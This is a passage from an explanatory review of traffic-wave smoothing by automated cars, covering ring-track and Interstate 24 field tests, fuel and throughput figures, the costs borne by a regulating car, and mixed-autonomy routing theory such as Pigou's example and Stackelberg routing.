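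The formula's weights discourage a long gap only slightly. Accelerating at 1 m/s² carries a penalty of 0.02, the same as adding four seconds to the time gap. Two fixed rules therefore limit the gap. The first makes the car speed up when the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds, whichever is longer. The second makes it brake when a collision would be less than six seconds away, calculated with a slightly exaggerated speed for safety. At 30 m/s behind a car at the same speed, the second rule keeps a gap of at least 30 metres.

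Lichtlé and colleagues tested the result on lines of 200 cars, eight of them (4 per cent) automated. The baseline was the same line with every car following the human law. They also ran a version in which human drivers could move into the gaps or leave the lane, with probabilities based on data from I-24. They report gains in miles per gallon, which the table converts to fuel saved. For example, a gain of 15.4 per cent in miles per gallon means 13 per cent less fuel.

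| Test recording | Fuel saved, no lane changes | Fuel saved, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (free flow) | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 7% |
| 4 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 15% | 8% |
| 6 (most stop-and-go waves) | 17% | 13% |

The headline fuel saving of over 15 per cent comes from the recording with the most waves. On the other five, with lane changes, the saving was between 6 and 9 per cent, which is still large for a change to one car in 25. On the recording with the most waves, the longer gaps also reduced throughput by 5 per cent, a serious loss on a road that is already full. The paper describes this as a trade-off, since longer gaps save more fuel but let fewer cars through.

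The controller also received target speeds from a central system that uses traffic data from further down the road. In simulation with no lane changes, removing these speeds reduced the gain in miles per gallon on the sixth recording from 20 to 17 per cent. Jang and colleagues describe a separate controller that uses only what a car can sense for itself, but learned to imitate one with data on the traffic ahead. It saved an average of 14.5 per cent of the energy over ten scenarios, against 16.6 per cent for the controller it imitated. In simulation, at least, most of the benefit does not depend on a central system.

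The fuel figures come from an equation. In a real car, fuel consumption jumps when the gearbox shifts, so an uneven speed can sometimes be the most economical for that model. Jang and colleagues explain that the research group smoothed out these jumps, partly because traffic contains many different models. In the smoothed equation, a constant speed always uses the least fuel under reasonable constraints. The smoothing is a sensible approximation for mixed traffic, but it builds some of the advantage of steady driving into the fuel figures.

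### Choosing a controller for the road

Before the Nashville test, the team compared about a dozen candidate controllers in the same kind of simulation, again with 4 per cent of the cars automated. Jang and colleagues give the results for three situations. The team chose a learned controller that combined two others, one for low speeds and one for high speeds. The table compares its performance with that of purely human traffic. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two versions of the central system.

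| Situation | Fuel saved | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | 17% or 23% | +2% or +3% | −2% |
| Free flow | None | About +1.5% | Less than +0.5% |

The controller saved the most fuel in the stop-and-go wave but raised throughput mainly at the bottleneck. Smoother traffic can therefore save fuel without letting many more cars through. Throughput rose slightly during the wave, whereas Lichtlé and colleagues found a 5 per cent loss, so the effect on throughput seems to depend on the controller and the recording. These figures come from very few recorded drives.

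The free-flow tests show why the team needed two controllers. Used on its own, the low-speed controller cut fuel use by 25 to 29 per cent, the second-best result of any candidate. It would look excellent if the system's only objective were to save fuel. But there were no waves to remove, so the saving came from making everyone drive more slowly. Average speed fell from 72 mph to 52 mph with one version of the central system and to 47 mph with the other.

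### The ring track in Arizona

Stern and colleagues used human drivers and measured fuel use directly, with a device in each car that read consumption from the diagnostic port. A camera in the middle of the track recorded every car's position. The fleet ranged from saloons to large pickups and SUVs. University employees with ordinary safe-driving training drove the cars other than the automated one.

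They ran three experiments, each lasting seven to ten minutes. In each pair of figures in the table, the first comes from the interval after a wave had appeared, while all the cars were still driving normally, and the second comes from the best interval with the regulating car in action.

| | A: FollowerStopper | B: trained human driver | C: PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on the track | 21 | 21 | 22 |
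| Speed variation (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 (−80.8%) | 2.36 → 1.19 (−49.5%) | 3.85 → 1.74 (−54.7%) |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 (−42.5%) | 21.8 → 17.0 (−22.1%) | 29.0 → 20.9 (−28.1%) |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 (+14.1%) | 1,828 → 2,008 (+9.8%) | 1,755 → 1,711 (−2.5%) |

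Speed variation and hard braking fell sharply in all three experiments, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop. In A and B, the wave also came back after the regulating car returned to normal driving. Switching the control on and off within one run is a reasonable test of whether it caused the improvement.

The throughput figures are less secure. They come from short intervals: the uncontrolled ones lasted 47 to 57 seconds, and the best of several in experiment A lasted 55. FollowerStopper first drove at a target of 6.5 m/s, which gave a throughput of 1,780 vehicles an hour, slightly below the figure with the wave. At 7.5 m/s throughput reached 2,085, a gain of 14 per cent. After the wave had returned at 8 m/s, the observer set the target back to 7.5 m/s, but throughput was only 1,938, a gain of 6 per cent. Fuel consumption was then 32 per cent lower than with the original wave, compared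 with 42.5 per cent lower the first time at 7.5 m/s.

In experiment B, throughput was 1,908 vehicles an hour in the interval after the driver stopped regulating, which included the wave. Regulation raised throughput by 5 per cent compared with that interval, and by 9.8 per cent compared with the first uncontrolled interval, when throughput was lower.

In Experiment C, traffic flowed well for the first 161 seconds, at 2,160 vehicles an hour and 17.7 litres per 100 km. A wave then cut throughput by 19 per cent. The PI controller removed most of the wave, but throughput did not recover. According to Stern and colleagues, the controller damped the wave less completely than FollowerStopper because it had no outside information, and it slightly lowered the average speed. A second wave formed while the controller was active, and it had to damp that one too.

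The number of cars on the ring doesn't change during a run, so a 14 per cent gain in throughput is a 14 per cent gain in speed. Cars can't overtake or leave, so over several laps the regulating car gains as much speed as the others, which isn't necessarily true on a motorway.

The simulations can also be checked against the track. Before the wave in experiment C, 22 real cars on 260 metres averaged about 7.1 m/s. Wu and colleagues' simulated drivers, with the same number of cars on the same length of track, reach only 4.82 m/s in perfectly even flow. Real drivers followed one another much more closely at a given speed than the equations assume. The speeds from such a simulator are therefore not informative, though its percentages may still be.

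### One car in rush-hour traffic

On 16 November 2022, Hayat and colleagues tested the idea on a four-lane stretch of Interstate 24 into Nashville. Their Toyota RAV4 drove 9.3 kilometres during the morning rush in the lane next to the slow lane. The motorway's I-24 MOTION system tracks every vehicle along 4.2 miles of road with 276 cameras on roadside poles, so the researchers could analyse the cars around theirs without putting equipment in them.

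They compared cars in the same lane as they passed through a single wave. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 metres in front of the RAV4 and 9.4 m²/s² over the first 400 metres behind it, or 52 per cent lower. Stern and colleagues used the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. By that measure, speed variation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s, or about 31 per cent, which is the fair comparison with the 49.5 to 80.8 per cent from the ring track.

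The effect faded with distance. The table compares cars within various distances behind the RAV4 with cars in the 1,400 metres ahead of it.

| Cars behind, up to | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

The article's introduction gives a reduction of 50 per cent over 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but its detailed figures support that only for about the first 600 metres. The reduction also depends on the baseline. Compared with only the 200 metres just ahead of the RAV4, where the oscillations were strongest, the reduction over the first 400 metres behind is 70 per cent.

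Cars ahead of the regulating vehicle are a convenient comparison because they drive on the same road at nearly the same time. However, they meet the wave at a different place and moment, and waves grow and shrink on their own. Hayat and colleagues therefore also looked at the far-left lane, which had no regulating car. There the wave travelled through the whole region and affected every vehicle. This makes it more plausible that the RAV4 caused the calm traffic behind it, although the authors compared the lanes by inspecting diagrams, not with a statistic, and analysed only one wave in one run.

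The run was also not fully automatic. The controller could only start above 20 mph, and a sharp cut-in or hard braking ahead could switch it off. When it switched off in traffic too slow to restart it, the driver followed its commands by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat read them from a screen. The RAV4 eventually caught up with the slowest part of the wave and had to brake. The study measured only speed. The researchers expected smoother traffic to use less fuel but did not estimate how much.

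### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The RAV4 was one of the 100 cars in the Nashville test, which the CIRCLES consortium called the MegaVanderTest. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the test ran during the morning rush hour on five days in the week of 14 November 2022, with several controllers based on mathematical models and on artificial intelligence. The team had earlier tried four cars with learned controllers on the same motorway. For that stage, Jang and colleagues report an energy saving of about 11 per cent in simulation. For the road runs, the team replayed the recorded drives in the simulator and found that the simulated and real cars behaved much alike.

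According to Lee and colleagues, the central server took live speeds from INRIX, a commercial traffic-data company, which supplied only one average speed across all lanes for each stretch of about half a mile. The data were about three minutes old, and delays can reach ten minutes in some cases. A stop-and-go wave moving backwards at 20 km/h covers a kilometre in three minutes, so its position in the raw data would be off by more than the length of one stretch.

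The server therefore worked out new target speeds every minute or so, as follows:

1. It used past INRIX data to predict the current speeds.
2. It combined the prediction with reports that the 100 cars sent every second, which gave speeds for individual lanes. Where the two disagreed, the cars' reports took precedence.
3. For each point on the road, it set the target to the average speed of traffic over a fixed distance ahead. If cars were doing 20 m/s over the next 500 metres and 10 m/s over the 500 metres after that, a one-kilometre window would give a target of 15 m/s.
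4. If it detected a bottleneck that stayed in one place, it set lower speeds upstream, so that cars would arrive more slowly and the bottleneck could let more of them through.

The averaging in the third step makes a regulating car slow down before it reaches the congestion, which opens the gap it needs to absorb a wave.

The cars were Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. The software could command the Toyotas' acceleration directly, but on the Nissans and Cadillacs it could only change the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control, much as a driver does with the buttons. The learned controller used on the road was the version that changes these settings. This makes the test more relevant to ordinary cars, since manufacturers could add such a function without giving outside software control over the accelerator and brakes.

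Lee and colleagues designed the system so that they could swap controllers easily and use data from one test to decide what to run less than 24 hours later. This was useful because the engineers had only a week on the road, but it makes the results harder to evaluate, since they used several controllers over the five mornings instead of repeating the same experiment.

The regulating cars were also sparser than in the simulations. Hayat and colleagues expected them to make up 1 to 3 per cent of traffic, compared with 4 per cent in the simulations used to choose a controller. In dense traffic with 40 cars per kilometre of lane, regulating cars spread evenly over the lanes would be roughly 800 metres apart at 3 per cent and 2.5 kilometres apart at 1 per cent. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the single RAV4, so at 1 per cent most of a lane would be beyond the reach of any regulating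 car, at least with that controller.

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by Berkeley's AI research laboratory, reports that the test as a whole produced smaller waves and energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent "around the controlled vehicles". This is encouraging for a public motorway and close to what the simulations predicted for wave-heavy traffic. However, the figure covers only vehicles near the regulating cars, so the saving for the whole motorway is correspondingly smaller if those vehicles are a small part of the traffic.

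Energy use is also harder to measure on the motorway than on the Arizona track. Roadside cameras record how cars move but not how much fuel they burn, so the fuel use of the surrounding human drivers has to be estimated with an equation. Like the simulations, that equation has a built-in tendency to give lower fuel use at steady speeds.

Cars close behind a regulating vehicle may differ from other cars for reasons unrelated to the control, such as the lane they are in or the part of a wave they have reached. A stronger design would switch the controllers on and off on comparable mornings, or at random within a morning, and use the cameras to count the fuel of every vehicle in the camera zone. With only 1 to 3 per cent of the cars regulating, though, the effect on the whole stream might be small next to the ordinary differences in demand, weather and accidents between rush hours, so a trial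 would probably need many more than five mornings to detect it.

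## What does the regulating vehicle give up?

A regulating car gives up time, road position and some comfort, but it burns less fuel because it brakes and accelerates less than the cars around it. On an ordinary trip each of these effects amounts to seconds or cents, so the car can gain or lose overall. Much depends on how many other drivers move into the gap ahead of it.

### The price of a long gap

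*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) reports that absorbing a wave can take a gap of up to 0.2 miles (about 320 metres), which is often impractical, and uses a limit of 0.1 miles (161 metres) for its main results. In a motorway lane moving at 10 m/s with cars 20 metres (two seconds) apart, a car would have to drop back 141 metres to open a 161-metre gap. It would then reach every point on the road 14 seconds later than it otherwise would. The learned controllers for the Nashville test allowed gaps of up to 120 metres at this speed, which would delay the car by up to 10 seconds.

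This delay occurs only once, however long the car keeps the gap, because after dropping back it drives at 10 m/s like the rest of the traffic. The car may also recover the time. When the car ahead slows for a wave, the regulating car keeps rolling and closes the gap. If it comes out of the wave 20 metres behind the same car, it has lost no time. On a single lane, the delay is permanent only if the car leaves the road with the gap still open, and even then 14 seconds is about 1 per cent of a 20-minute trip.

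On a road with several lanes, other drivers can take the space. At 20-metre spacing, a 161-metre gap has room for seven more cars, and the cost of letting them in depends on how the controller reacts:

- If it lets the gap shrink, seven newcomers eventually fill it. The 14 seconds are then gone for good, two for each newcomer, and so is the space for absorbing a wave.
- If it drops back to restore the gap each time, every cut-in adds another two seconds, without limit.

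Suppose the second car meets one cut-in a minute on a 20-minute trip. It loses 14 + 20 × 2 = 54 seconds, or 4.5 per cent of the trip. With three cut-ins a minute, it loses more than two minutes. These cut-in rates are invented for illustration, and the time lost depends heavily on them.

Most of the time lost to cut-ins is gained by other drivers. Each cut-in sets the regulating car and everyone behind it back one place, but the cars in the lane the driver left move up one. Total travel time J therefore hardly changes, while the regulating car's own utility U_i falls.

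### Cut-ins, tailgating and comfort on real roads

Ji and colleagues warn that a long gap encourages other drivers to move in and impatient drivers behind to tailgate. They write that researchers observed both in earlier field experiments, and cite *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment* by Nice, Gunter and colleagues. That article gives no count of either behaviour, so it can't supply the missing rate for the example above. It does contain useful evidence about a related drawback, the unpleasantness of driving more slowly than everyone else.

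Nice and colleagues drove two automated Toyota RAV4s in the left-most lane of Interstate 24 during the morning rush. The cars were meant to obey variable speed limits, which are lowered on overhead signs as congestion builds ahead. Other drivers often ignored the signs. On one morning, about 24 per cent of the speeds recorded by roadside radar were more than 10 mph above the posted limit, and shortly before one near-standstill, speeds exceeded the limit by over 25 mph. A car that obeyed the limit would have been an obstacle to faster traffic.

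Their software therefore sets a compromise speed. It uses the car's radar to estimate the speed of faster traffic nearby, subtracts an offset, and drives at the result or the posted limit, whichever is higher, up to a maximum speed. With traffic at 30 m/s, a posted limit of 20 m/s and an offset of 4 m/s, the car drives at 26 m/s. The driver could choose an offset of 2, 4 or 6 m/s. In the tests, drivers mostly chose 2 m/s and found the car too slow at the default of 4 m/s, about 9 mph.

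These were a handful of people working on an experiment, and presumably more patient than ordinary owners. Nice and colleagues write that, without the compromise, the car would have spent a minute or so at the crest of each wave travelling 10 to 15 mph slower than the traffic, which they call uncomfortable for a passenger. They argue that owners won't switch on a system that drives much more slowly than human drivers. A controller that keeps up with traffic probably smooths it less, so keeping owners willing to use it means giving up some of the benefit to others.

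Cut-ins also interrupt the automation. *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, tested factory driver-assistance systems with ordinary gaps in heavy traffic. It found that drivers frequently had to intervene, and it specifically recommends improving how the systems respond to cut-ins. When a close cut-in switched off the wave-damping controller that Hayat and colleagues tested near Nashville, the driver had to rebuild a suitable gap by hand before turning it on again. A long gap creates another problem. If the radar loses the car ahead and the software keeps using the last speed it measured, the automated car may drive too slowly, and the gap then stays too long for the radar to find the other car again. Hayat and colleagues therefore made the software gradually increase its estimate of the gap, so that the automated car speeds up and closes in.

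Human drivers might also learn to take advantage of cautious cars. Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, models a cut-in as a game in which a human driver weighs the speed to be gained against the effort and the risk of a collision. The driver knows that an automated car will brake, so the risk counts for almost nothing, but assumes that a human-driven car will hold its speed, which makes the risk prohibitive. There is therefore a range of gap sizes, which Song calls the "exploitation window", where people cut in on automated cars but not on one another. In the model, these cut-ins lower the road's capacity, most severely when about 45 per cent of the cars are automated.

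Song assumes the difference between the two kinds of opponent and tests its consequences only in simulation. Drivers would also need to recognise which cars are automated, and a RAV4 with altered cruise control looks like any other RAV4. The model concerns aggressive entries into short gaps, which force the car behind to brake. Moving into a 161-metre gap is an ordinary lane change, so the regulating car would usually lose its place without being forced to brake. Forced braking becomes more likely once several cars have filled the space.

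### What smoothing saves the car that does it

The regulating car also saves fuel for itself, which has to be weighed against what it gives up. Ji and colleagues have the most data on this. They used weekday mornings from 17 May to 19 July 2024 on the camera-covered stretch of I-24, leaving out holidays and days with major disruptions, which left 40 days. From the measured speeds they reconstructed more than 500,000 trips by imaginary vehicles that move at the average speed of the traffic around them, and kept the trips that averaged below 50 mph.

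For each trip, they then computed the smoothest alternative that met these conditions:

- The car starts and finishes at the same places, times and speeds as before.
- It never gets ahead of the original trip.
- It never falls more than a set distance behind the original trip.
- It doesn't reverse, and its acceleration, braking and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within physical limits.

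The calculation penalises uneven acceleration and departures from the trip's average speed. The third condition caps how far the car can fall behind its own original path, so a cap of 161 metres allows up to 161 metres more than the gap the car would have kept anyway. Ji and colleagues estimated emissions for both versions with MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's model, which assigns an emission rate to each second of driving according to the vehicle's speed and the power it needs per tonne.

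With the 0.1-mile cap, a passenger car's CO2 emissions fell by 9.80 to 14.08 per cent, depending on the lane. In MOVES, a cut in CO2 is equivalent to a cut in fuel. Carbon monoxide fell by 12.94 to 25.70 per cent, hydrocarbons by 24.29 to 29.76 per cent and nitrogen oxides by 29.40 to 36.03 per cent. Averaged over all lanes, CO2 fell by about 11 per cent for a passenger car, 26 per cent for a tractor-trailer on short-haul work and 32 per cent for a single-unit lorry. The percentage cut was therefore two to three times as large for lorries, which also tend to use the right-hand lanes, where the savings were greatest.

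A much shorter gap keeps most of the benefit. With the gap capped at 0.02 miles (32 metres), passenger cars still saved 6 to 11 per cent of their fuel. At 10 m/s, falling back 32 metres puts the car about three seconds behind and leaves room for one extra car. An owner who cared only about fuel would have good reason to keep to that cap, although fully absorbing a wave for the drivers behind can take ten times the distance.

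The savings also varied from day to day, from about 2.5 to 17.5 per cent, and were smallest on a morning when an incident had closed several lanes. In very slow traffic, smoothing saved the owner almost nothing and could even increase emissions, because a car would need an unreasonably long gap to drive steadily through a long, deep slowdown.

The calculation provides a benchmark rather than a controller, because it uses the whole recorded trip, including upcoming waves that a real car would have to predict. It also assumes that nobody cuts in and that the traffic ahead and behind doesn't react. Ji and colleagues fixed the travel time, so the results can't show how much time smoothing would add. They do show that, with perfect foresight, a car could save much of the fuel wasted in waves without arriving later. Ji and colleagues call the estimate conservative because it treats one car at a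 time, and several smoothing cars together might save more. For a single car, though, the estimate is optimistic because it assumes perfect foresight.

To compare the fuel with the lost time in round numbers, suppose that a car burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres and a tractor-trailer 35, that fuel costs a dollar a litre, and that the trip covers 12 kilometres at 10 m/s. Suppose also that an hour of the car driver's time is worth $18, and an hour of the tractor-trailer and its driver $60.

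| | Car | Tractor-trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for the trip | 0.96 litres | 4.2 litres |
| Share saved (Ji and colleagues) | 11% | 26% |
| Value of the fuel saved | 10.6 cents | $1.09 |
| Value of one second | 0.5 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Delay that the saving pays for | 21 seconds | 65 seconds |

The car saves money overall if it finishes with its 161-metre gap open and has had no more than three cut-ins. With the 54-second delay in the earlier example, it loses money, while the lorry would still save a little. The table is biased towards regulating because it combines the benchmark's perfect foresight with delays that the benchmark excludes, and omits the cost of discomfort. A car owner may not notice ten cents, but a haulage company that sends lorries along the same congested road every day probably would notice a dollar a trip.

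A test with real cars also found that the smoothing car gains. Ard, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic*, drove a petrol Mazda and an electric Nissan Leaf on a test track while a computer simulated the rest of the traffic, a single lane of 74 vehicles. The software planned about 16 seconds ahead, balancing gentle acceleration against keeping a target distance. It optimised only the car's own trip. The baseline was the same car driven by a formula that imitates a human driver.

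| Automated car | Fuel, Mazda | Energy, Leaf | Travel time, Mazda | Fuel used by traffic behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone behind a human driver | −12% | −8% | 0% | −0.4% |
| Last of six connected cars | −23% | −21% | −1.9% | −4.5% |
| Simpler formula with long gaps | −15% | −9% | −1.1% | +0.9% |

The lone car saved about 0.32 litres. If each of the 11 cars behind it saved 0.4 per cent of what the baseline car burned, they saved roughly 0.11 litres in total. Most of the benefit went to the car that did the smoothing, which lost no time. A car can drive smoothly without helping the traffic behind it, though. The formula in the last row saved fuel for the car using it but more than doubled its average gap, from 28 to 59 metres, and the traffic behind burned slightly more fuel.

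Chen and colleagues remark that regulators often improve traffic but reduce their own utility. This fairly describes the time and road position that a car risks on a busy road with several lanes. But these results suggest that the regulator saves fuel, at least with moderate smoothing on a single lane.

### Regulating as a public good

Smooth traffic is close to what economists call a public good, something that benefits everyone nearby whether or not they helped to provide it. Suppose that each car that regulates gives up c and provides a benefit b to each of n vehicles, including itself. The total benefit is nb, so regulating is worthwhile for the group when nb > c. The regulating car receives only b, so regulating is worthwhile for its owner only when b > c. When c lies between b and nb, every driver would be better off if all of them regulated, but each one does better by leaving it to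 others.

Suppose regulating costs a car 15 cents (c) and gives each of the 24 cars (n), including itself, a benefit of 2 cents (b). If all 24 cars regulate, each receives 24 × 2 = 48 cents and pays 15, a net gain of 33 cents. A driver who drops out still receives 46 cents from the other 23 and pays nothing. Dropping out gains a driver 13 cents whatever the others do, so every driver drops out and ends up with zero.

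In this simple version, every regulating car adds the same benefit. Real traffic is different, since one car was enough to calm a ring of 21 or 22 cars and a second would have added little. That makes the problem closer to a volunteer's dilemma, in which one person has to act and everyone prefers that it be someone else. A driver may be willing to regulate if nobody else will, but has little reason to once another car has started.

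### Position in the line

The model assumes that every car gets the same benefit b. This is roughly true on a ring, where the regulating car also benefits from the smoother traffic it creates. If the wave there is strong enough, the regulating car can gain more than it gives up (b > c), so its owner needs no other incentive.

On an open road, the regulating car's own return is only the fuel it saves by driving smoothly, f. The owner gains from regulating when f > c, and the group gains when f + nb > c, where n now counts only the cars behind. In the example with the 54-second delay, c is 27 cents and f is 10.6, which leaves the owner 16.4 cents short. Hayat and colleagues' car reduced oscillations for about 600 metres, a stretch that holds 24 cars at 40 per kilometre. If each of those 24 gained more than 0.7 cents, the group would be better off. That is a small gain, but it has to be net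 of the time those drivers lose, because each cut-in ahead of the regulating car also puts them back a place.

The best position is probably just behind the regulating car, where Hayat and colleagues measured the largest reduction in speed variance. The driver there gets the steadiest traffic without keeping a long gap that other cars can fill.

The leader of a line of automated cars is also at a disadvantage because it knows less about what the car ahead will do. In Ard and colleagues' connected string, each car sent its planned movements to the one behind, so the last car could prepare for them, but the first car followed a human driver and had to guess. Ard and colleagues measured only the last car, which saved 23 per cent of its fuel with the petrol engine. The leader's situation was much like that of their lone automated car, which saved 12 per cent, so it probably saved about half as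 much as the last car. The leader would therefore have the least to gain from taking part, although the whole string depends on it to meet the disturbance first.

The conflict disappears if the regulating car has no trip of its own. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) describes jam-absorption driving, in which a dedicated vehicle slows down early and then speeds up promptly once the wave has cleared. The vehicle needn't be automated. Police cars on Californian freeways already hold back fast traffic by swerving from side to side, which also keeps other cars from passing. The cost c is then the driver's wages, which the public pays.

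He and colleagues note that this method has not been field-tested, and that the early slowdown may set off a second wave among the cars behind. They cite a related trial on the Dutch A12 motorway, which used electronic speed limits instead of a dedicated car. The trial cleared some waves, but in other cases the lower limits triggered new ones.

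## What does routing for the common good cost the passengers sent the long way?

Passengers whose car takes a longer road to relieve a crowded one may lose no time or several minutes, depending on what their trip is compared with. It can take no longer than it did before the regulation began, yet far longer than the trips of drivers who stayed on the crowded road. An example with two imaginary roads shows how.

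### Pigou's two roads

The example goes back to the economist A. C. Pigou. Every driver travels from one town to another by either of two roads. Road A always takes an hour. Road B takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do and an hour if they all do.

Road B is never slower than road A, so drivers who choose the fastest road for themselves all take B, and each needs an hour. This is the user equilibrium, because no driver can save time by switching alone. The average travel time is x × x for the drivers on B plus (1 − x) × 1 for those on A. It is lowest at the system optimum, x = 0.5, where half the drivers take 30 minutes, the other half take an hour, and the average is 45 minutes.

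The two outcomes differ because drivers ignore the delay they cause. A driver who joins road B spends x hours on it and also slows everyone already there, by x hours in total. This added delay is the driver's marginal cost, which is zero on road A. Drivers who counted both their own time and the delay they cause would compare 2x hours on B with one hour on A, and would stop joining B once it carried half the traffic.

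Now suppose that 30 per cent of the cars are automated and a planner sends them all along road A. The human drivers stay on B, which now takes 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes. The average travel time falls to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 hours, about 47 minutes. The people in the automated cars still need an hour, so the change is a Pareto improvement. But a single automated car that switched to road B would save its passengers 18 minutes, and the planner has nothing to offer them for staying on A.

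### When the long way also slows down

Nobody loses in Pigou's example because road A takes an hour however many cars use it. Real roads slow down as they fill. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulate 1,000 drivers who choose daily between a short road with little capacity and a long road with more:

time on the short road = 5 × (1 + (cars/500)²) minutes

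time on the long road = 15 × (1 + (cars/800)²) minutes

According to these formulas, about 755 cars take the short road and 245 take the long one at the user equilibrium, and every trip takes 16.4 minutes. At the system optimum, about 600 cars take the short road and the average trip takes 14.8 minutes.

Suppose a planner sends 400 automated cars along the long road. The 600 human drivers all take the short road and need 12.2 minutes, 4.2 less than at the user equilibrium. The automated cars need 18.8 minutes, 2.3 more than at the equilibrium. Total travel time falls by about 1,600 minutes a day, but the passengers sent the long way could each save more than six minutes by switching to the short road.

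With only 200 automated cars, the planner has no effect. At the user equilibrium, 245 drivers already use the long road. As the planner sends automated cars there, human drivers move to the short road until the two times are equal again, and every trip still takes 16.4 minutes. If human drivers respond as precisely as the equilibrium assumes, the planner therefore needs more than 245 automated cars to have any effect. Real drivers are less precise, so fewer cars may still bring some benefit.

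### How much selfish routing can waste

The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst user equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. In Pigou's example it is 60/45, or 4/3, which is also the highest possible value for any network where all vehicles are alike and the travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic.

Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, show that no such limit holds in mixed traffic. In their example, one road always takes an hour. The other takes nine hours multiplied by the flow of human-driven cars, and automated cars do not slow it. There is one unit of automated traffic and a ninth of a unit of human traffic. If everyone is selfish, all the cars take the second road, the human drivers slow it to an hour, and total travel time is 10/9. In the best arrangement, the human drivers take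 the first road and the automated cars take the second, where their travel time is zero. The total is then 1/9, so the price of anarchy is 10. Replacing the nine with a larger number, and reducing the human traffic to match, raises the price of anarchy without limit.

In this example, the human drivers have to make the sacrifice. A planner who controls only the automated cars can't improve anything, because the human drivers fill the second road whatever those cars do. The price of anarchy compares selfish routing with routing by a planner who controls everyone, so a high value doesn't mean that controlling only the automated cars would recover the waste.

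A limit returns if automated cars take up some room. Lazar and colleagues define the degree of asymmetry, k, as the largest ratio between the road space that one type of car needs and the space that the other needs on the same road. They consider values from 1 to 4 realistic. The limit also depends on σ, the power to which delay rises with traffic. It is the smaller of two expressions,

k^σ / (1 − ξ) and 1 / (1 − kξ), where ξ = σ × (σ + 1)^(−(σ+1)/σ),

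and the second applies only if kξ is below 1. The usual engineering formula for delay has σ = 4. The expressions give these limits:

| Space ratio k | Delay rises in a straight line (σ = 1) | Delay rises with the fourth power (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all cars alike) | 1.33 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 4 | 174 |

The large numbers come from rather contrived networks. Lazar and colleagues give an example with k = 2 and σ = 4 that has a price of anarchy of 16. Human-driven cars take up twice as much space as automated cars on one road, the reverse is true on another, and each type ends up on the road where it takes up the most room. They suggest that real roads might differ in this way, with automated cars keeping longer gaps than people do on neighbourhood streets and shorter ones on motorways. But the figures are limits on the worst case, and a typical city could be far below them.

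The theorem rests on several simplifications:

- Automated cars help only by following more closely, and do nothing to damp waves.
- Automated and human-driven cars are mixed at random along the road.
- Traffic on one road doesn't slow another.
- Delay always rises with flow, so the model has no jams, in which flow is low and delay is high.

Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018), in *Altruistic Autonomy*, drop the last of these and use the fundamental diagram instead. Once the model includes jams, the same number of selfish drivers can settle into a fast equilibrium or a slow one, so the choice of equilibrium matters too. In their traffic simulation, moving from the worst selfish equilibrium to the best selfish one halved the average delay without any altruism, and the best arrangement with altruistic automated cars halved it again.

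### Letting the controlled cars move first

In Stackelberg routing, a central planner (the leader) routes a controlled share of the traffic, anticipating that the other drivers (the followers) will choose their own quickest routes. The review *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) credits the idea to 1997 work by Korilis and co-workers, before anyone proposed automated cars as the controlled share.

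The planner still needs a rule for choosing the routes. Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, adapt a simple one called SCALE. The planner works out the system optimum for all the traffic, then sends the controlled cars along each road in the same proportions. If the controlled share is α, all cars take up the same space and delay rises in a straight line, the price of anarchy under SCALE is at most

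(1 + √(1 − α))² / (2 × (1 + √(1 − α)) − 1).

The formula gives the familiar 4/3 when the planner controls no cars, 1.26 when it controls 30 per cent and 1 when it controls them all. Kolarich and Mehr derive a similar limit for automated cars that take up less space than human-driven ones.

SCALE works on a network of any shape, but it can do poorly on a particular one. In Pigou's example with 30 per cent automated cars, it sends half of them along each road. Road B then carries 85 per cent of the traffic and takes 51 minutes, and the average trip takes 52 minutes, compared with 47 when all the automated cars take road A. SCALE also treats their passengers unequally, since half the automated cars take 60 minutes and the other half 51.

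A limit on the price of anarchy compares the outcome with the optimum, and doesn't guarantee an improvement on what selfish drivers would have done. Yi and Wei study automated cars that each choose the route with the lowest sum of own time and marginal cost, on the assumption that all other cars stay where they are. These cars never make matters worse on networks where the only choice is between roads running side by side, as in Pigou's example. They change nothing if all the routes take the same time when empty, because own time and marginal cost then rank the routes in the same order. (Both results assume that delay rises with the same power of traffic on every road.)

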